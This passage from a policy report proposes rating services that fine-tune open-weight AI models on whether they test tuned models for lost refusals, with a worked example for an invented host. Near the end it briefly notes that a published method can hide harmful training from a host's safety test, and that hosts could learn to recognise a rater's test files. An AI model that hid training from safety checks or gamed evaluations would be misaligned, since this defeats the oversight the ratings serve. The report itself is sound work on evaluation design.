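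These results are only a rough guide, because hosts differ from polluters. Manufacturers in the United States have to report their pollution to the government, so Sharkey and Bromley could check pollution levels without relying on the rating. Researchers have no such figures for hosts. A host that received a poor score might start testing its tuned models or might only rewrite its documentation, and outsiders would see the same improvement in the score. Investors also used environmental ratings, whereas a host's score would matter mostly to customers, who may care more about price. Still, adding a basic test looks like the kind of cheap improvement that Chatterji and Toffel expected companies to make.

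### Ratings of services

Some tests already compare hosts of the same open-weight model, though not for safety. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them on its own servers. Users told the company that Kimi was getting odd benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these cases to wrong settings, but also reports widespread differences between the company's own service and those of other hosts. Customers couldn't tell whether the model or the host had caused a poor answer.

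Moonshot responded with tests that anyone can run. The original version covers tool calls, the requests a model sends to other programs, which must be in an exact format. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from November 15, 2025, for the Kimi K2 Thinking model, which made 1,703 tool calls on Fireworks AI's servers, all of them valid. The tests also measure whether a host's copy of the model calls tools in the same situations as Moonshot's own copy. EvalScope's *k2_verifier* gives a similarity of 0.73 as the rough pass mark.

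A newer version adds tests on images, long mathematical answers and programming, and the full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also lets hosts try new models before release so they can fix faults early, and has promised to maintain a public table of results. At least one engineer has already used the tests to make improvements. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how Kimi K2 performed far worse on vLLM, a program for running models, than on Moonshot's service, and how the engineer used the gap to look for the faults.

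A host could pass all of these tests without filtering any harmful answers. The same method would work for safety, though, and wouldn't require any company to fill in a form. A tester could fine-tune the same open-weight model on the same file at several hosts, then give each tuned model the same unsafe requests. Differences in the answers would come mostly from the hosts, because the developer's training is identical.

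Moonshot AI isn't a neutral rater, because it competes for customers with the hosts it tests. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an outside evaluation as confirmation that Moonshot's own service makes Kimi much better at tool calls. That may well be true, and outsiders can check because the tests are mostly public. Safety tests would be better run by someone who sells neither models nor hosting.

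Consumer Reports, an independent American nonprofit that tests products, has set a precedent for rating hosts. Its 2025 report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed six services that copy a person's voice from a recording. Scammers have used such copies to impersonate relatives in trouble. As with hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data to the company's servers, and the company can check the data before processing it.

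The testers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required customers to tick a box, or do something similar, to confirm that they had the right to use the voice. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account.

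The other two checks were stricter but still imperfect. Resemble AI required a live recording, which the testers faked by playing existing audio from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read out a statement of consent. NBC Miami described this as somewhat effective, since the main way to fake the statement was to clone the voice with another service. But four of the other five services would have cloned it for anyone who ticked a box, so Descript's protection depended on its competitors. Similarly, a customer determined to get a harmful model can get around a careful host by using a less careful one, which is one reason to rate hosts together instead of praising the best one.

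Consumer Reports tested what the safeguards did, which none of the four ratings does for fine-tuning. It could do this safely because the colleague had agreed. The standard was also simple, because cloning someone's voice without consent is nearly always wrong. Fine-tuning has no such standard, because a medical file that is harmless at a clinic can still weaken a model's refusals. Consumer Reports also argued that products with minimal safeguards may break existing consumer protection laws, which gave the companies a stronger reason to respond than a low rank would.

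### Three forms a rating could take

A rater could add hosts to an existing index, make a separate table for them, or write a hosting module, which is a short set of questions for every company that sells fine-tuning.

| Form | Companies it would compare | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts in an existing index | Hosts and developers, on the same criteria | An established method and audience | Most criteria concern how a company builds models |
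| Separate table | Hosts with one another | Every question can suit a host | Leaves out developers that fine-tune only their own models |
| Hosting module | All sellers of fine-tuning, whoever developed the model | Customers can compare all the services open to them | Raters must add both companies and questions |

The first form would take the least work but give the worst results. Of the FMTI's 100 indicators, 64 concern the model itself or the resources that go into it. A company that only hosts might earn none of these, in which case it could score at most 36, below the 2025 average of 41. The team could let a host earn some of the 64 by naming the developer that holds the information, but readers would learn nothing about the host from those points. The AI Safety Index has a similar problem, since only one of its 37 indicators concerns fine-tuning.

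A separate table would solve this and be easy to read, and a rater could start with four or five companies. But a table restricted to open-weight models would leave out Google's service for fine-tuning its own Gemini models. A business choosing between fine-tuning Gemini at Google and Qwen at Amazon would find only the Amazon option in the table. The table would also cover only some of the fine-tuning that Thinking Machines Lab and Microsoft offer.

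The module is the best of the three, because the risk to the customer depends on what happens during the fine-tuning job, not on who trained the original model. It would apply to Google and Amazon as well as to Together AI. Raters should print the module's score beside a company's existing score and not add the two together, because otherwise a company could make up for careless hosting by documenting its energy use.

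A company may treat some models differently from others, so the module should also name the model it covers. A single score for Microsoft, for example, would hide the uncertainty about whether the company tests tuned Mistral models. A developer that publishes weights but runs no fine-tuning service would have no module score. Questions about how well its models resist tampering belong in the main index.

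Either of the two large ratings could include this. The Future of Life Institute could add a few questions on hosted fine-tuning to its company survey, but would have to send the survey to companies it doesn't otherwise grade. The FMTI team has more experience in getting companies to disclose information, but would have to look beyond flagship models. A small group could also publish the module on its own, as Stein-Perlman did with AI Lab Watch, but would need a plan for keeping the scores up to date.

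### A sample indicator

The following indicator, written for this report, could be part of such a module. It covers testing the tuned model because that check is the most likely to help a customer who means no harm.

Its definition is: "Does the company test each fine-tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can use or download it?" A company can earn up to four points for what it discloses. It earns one each for:

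- a commitment to test every tuned model
- testing every version that the customer can obtain, including checkpoints
- publishing the kinds of harm tested and the result that counts as a failure
- publishing, at least once a year, how many models it tested and how many failed

A company gets no point for a phrase such as "we may test". If it says nothing, the rater also gives it no point but records "not disclosed" instead of "no". The company doesn't have to publish the test questions, because publishing them would help people train a model to pass.

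The rater then runs a trial and reports the result separately as passed, failed or not permitted. Suppose the model is gpt-oss-20b. Its weights are public, so the rater can first fine-tune it on its own machine to see how a file affects it. The rater looks for two harmless files, one that clearly weakens the model's refusals and one that doesn't affect them, and submits each file to the host three times because chance affects the outcome.

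To pass, the host must respond to the weakened model in at least two of the three attempts by blocking it, warning the customer, or repairing it so that it refuses about as often as the original. The host must also let the other file through at least twice, so a host that rejects everything or accepts everything would fail. The same rules apply whether or not the customer can download the result, since a warning is just as useful before a download.

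Northgate is an invented host that fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b and lets customers download the tuned weights. This table shows its score for disclosure.

| Requirement | What Northgate discloses | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to test every tuned model | "We test every model before deployment" | 1 |
| All versions tested | Customers can download checkpoints, but only the final version gets a test | 0 |
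| Contents and pass mark | Four kinds of harm; a model fails if more than 5% of its answers are harmful | 1 |
| Yearly figures | Not disclosed | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2 of 4** |

For the trial, the rater uses one file of medical conversations and one of customer-service conversations. On the rater's own machine, the original model gives harmful answers to 9 of 300 unsafe requests, or 3%. After training on the medical file, it gives harmful answers to 51, or 17%. Training on the customer-service file makes no clear difference. Northgate approves all six tuned models without a warning. The three trained on the medical file give between 45 and 54 harmful answers each, so Northgate fails the trial.

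Northgate's published score would be "2 of 4, trial failed". A clinic that read this would know that Northgate runs a test and that the test missed a problem much like the one the clinic might have. It could choose another host or test the model itself. The rater should keep the disclosure score and the trial result separate, because Northgate could raise its disclosure score to 4 by testing checkpoints and publishing its figures, but it would still fail the trial until it improved the test.

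Williams and colleagues suggest that criteria for deciding which modified models to regulate should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. By the same standards, the sample indicator does reasonably well on ease of measurement and breadth. It is a fair proxy for accidental loss of refusals but a poor one for deliberate misuse, since someone using Halawi and colleagues' method could hide harmful training from the host's test. To cover deliberate misuse, a module would need other questions, on monitoring and on how the host responds to abuse.

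A bigger concern is that once a rater has published its results, a host could learn to recognise the two files and give them special treatment. The rater would therefore need to use ordinary-looking customer accounts and new files for each edition. That may conflict with some hosts' terms, such as Thinking Machines Lab's ban on benchmarking, and the rater would then have to print "not permitted" instead of a result.

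The trial wouldn't cost much. Six runs at each of four hosts would cost less than $960 (6 × 4 × $40) at the price Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI, which was less than $40 a job. Larger models would cost more, and the rater would also have to pay for its own computing and staff.
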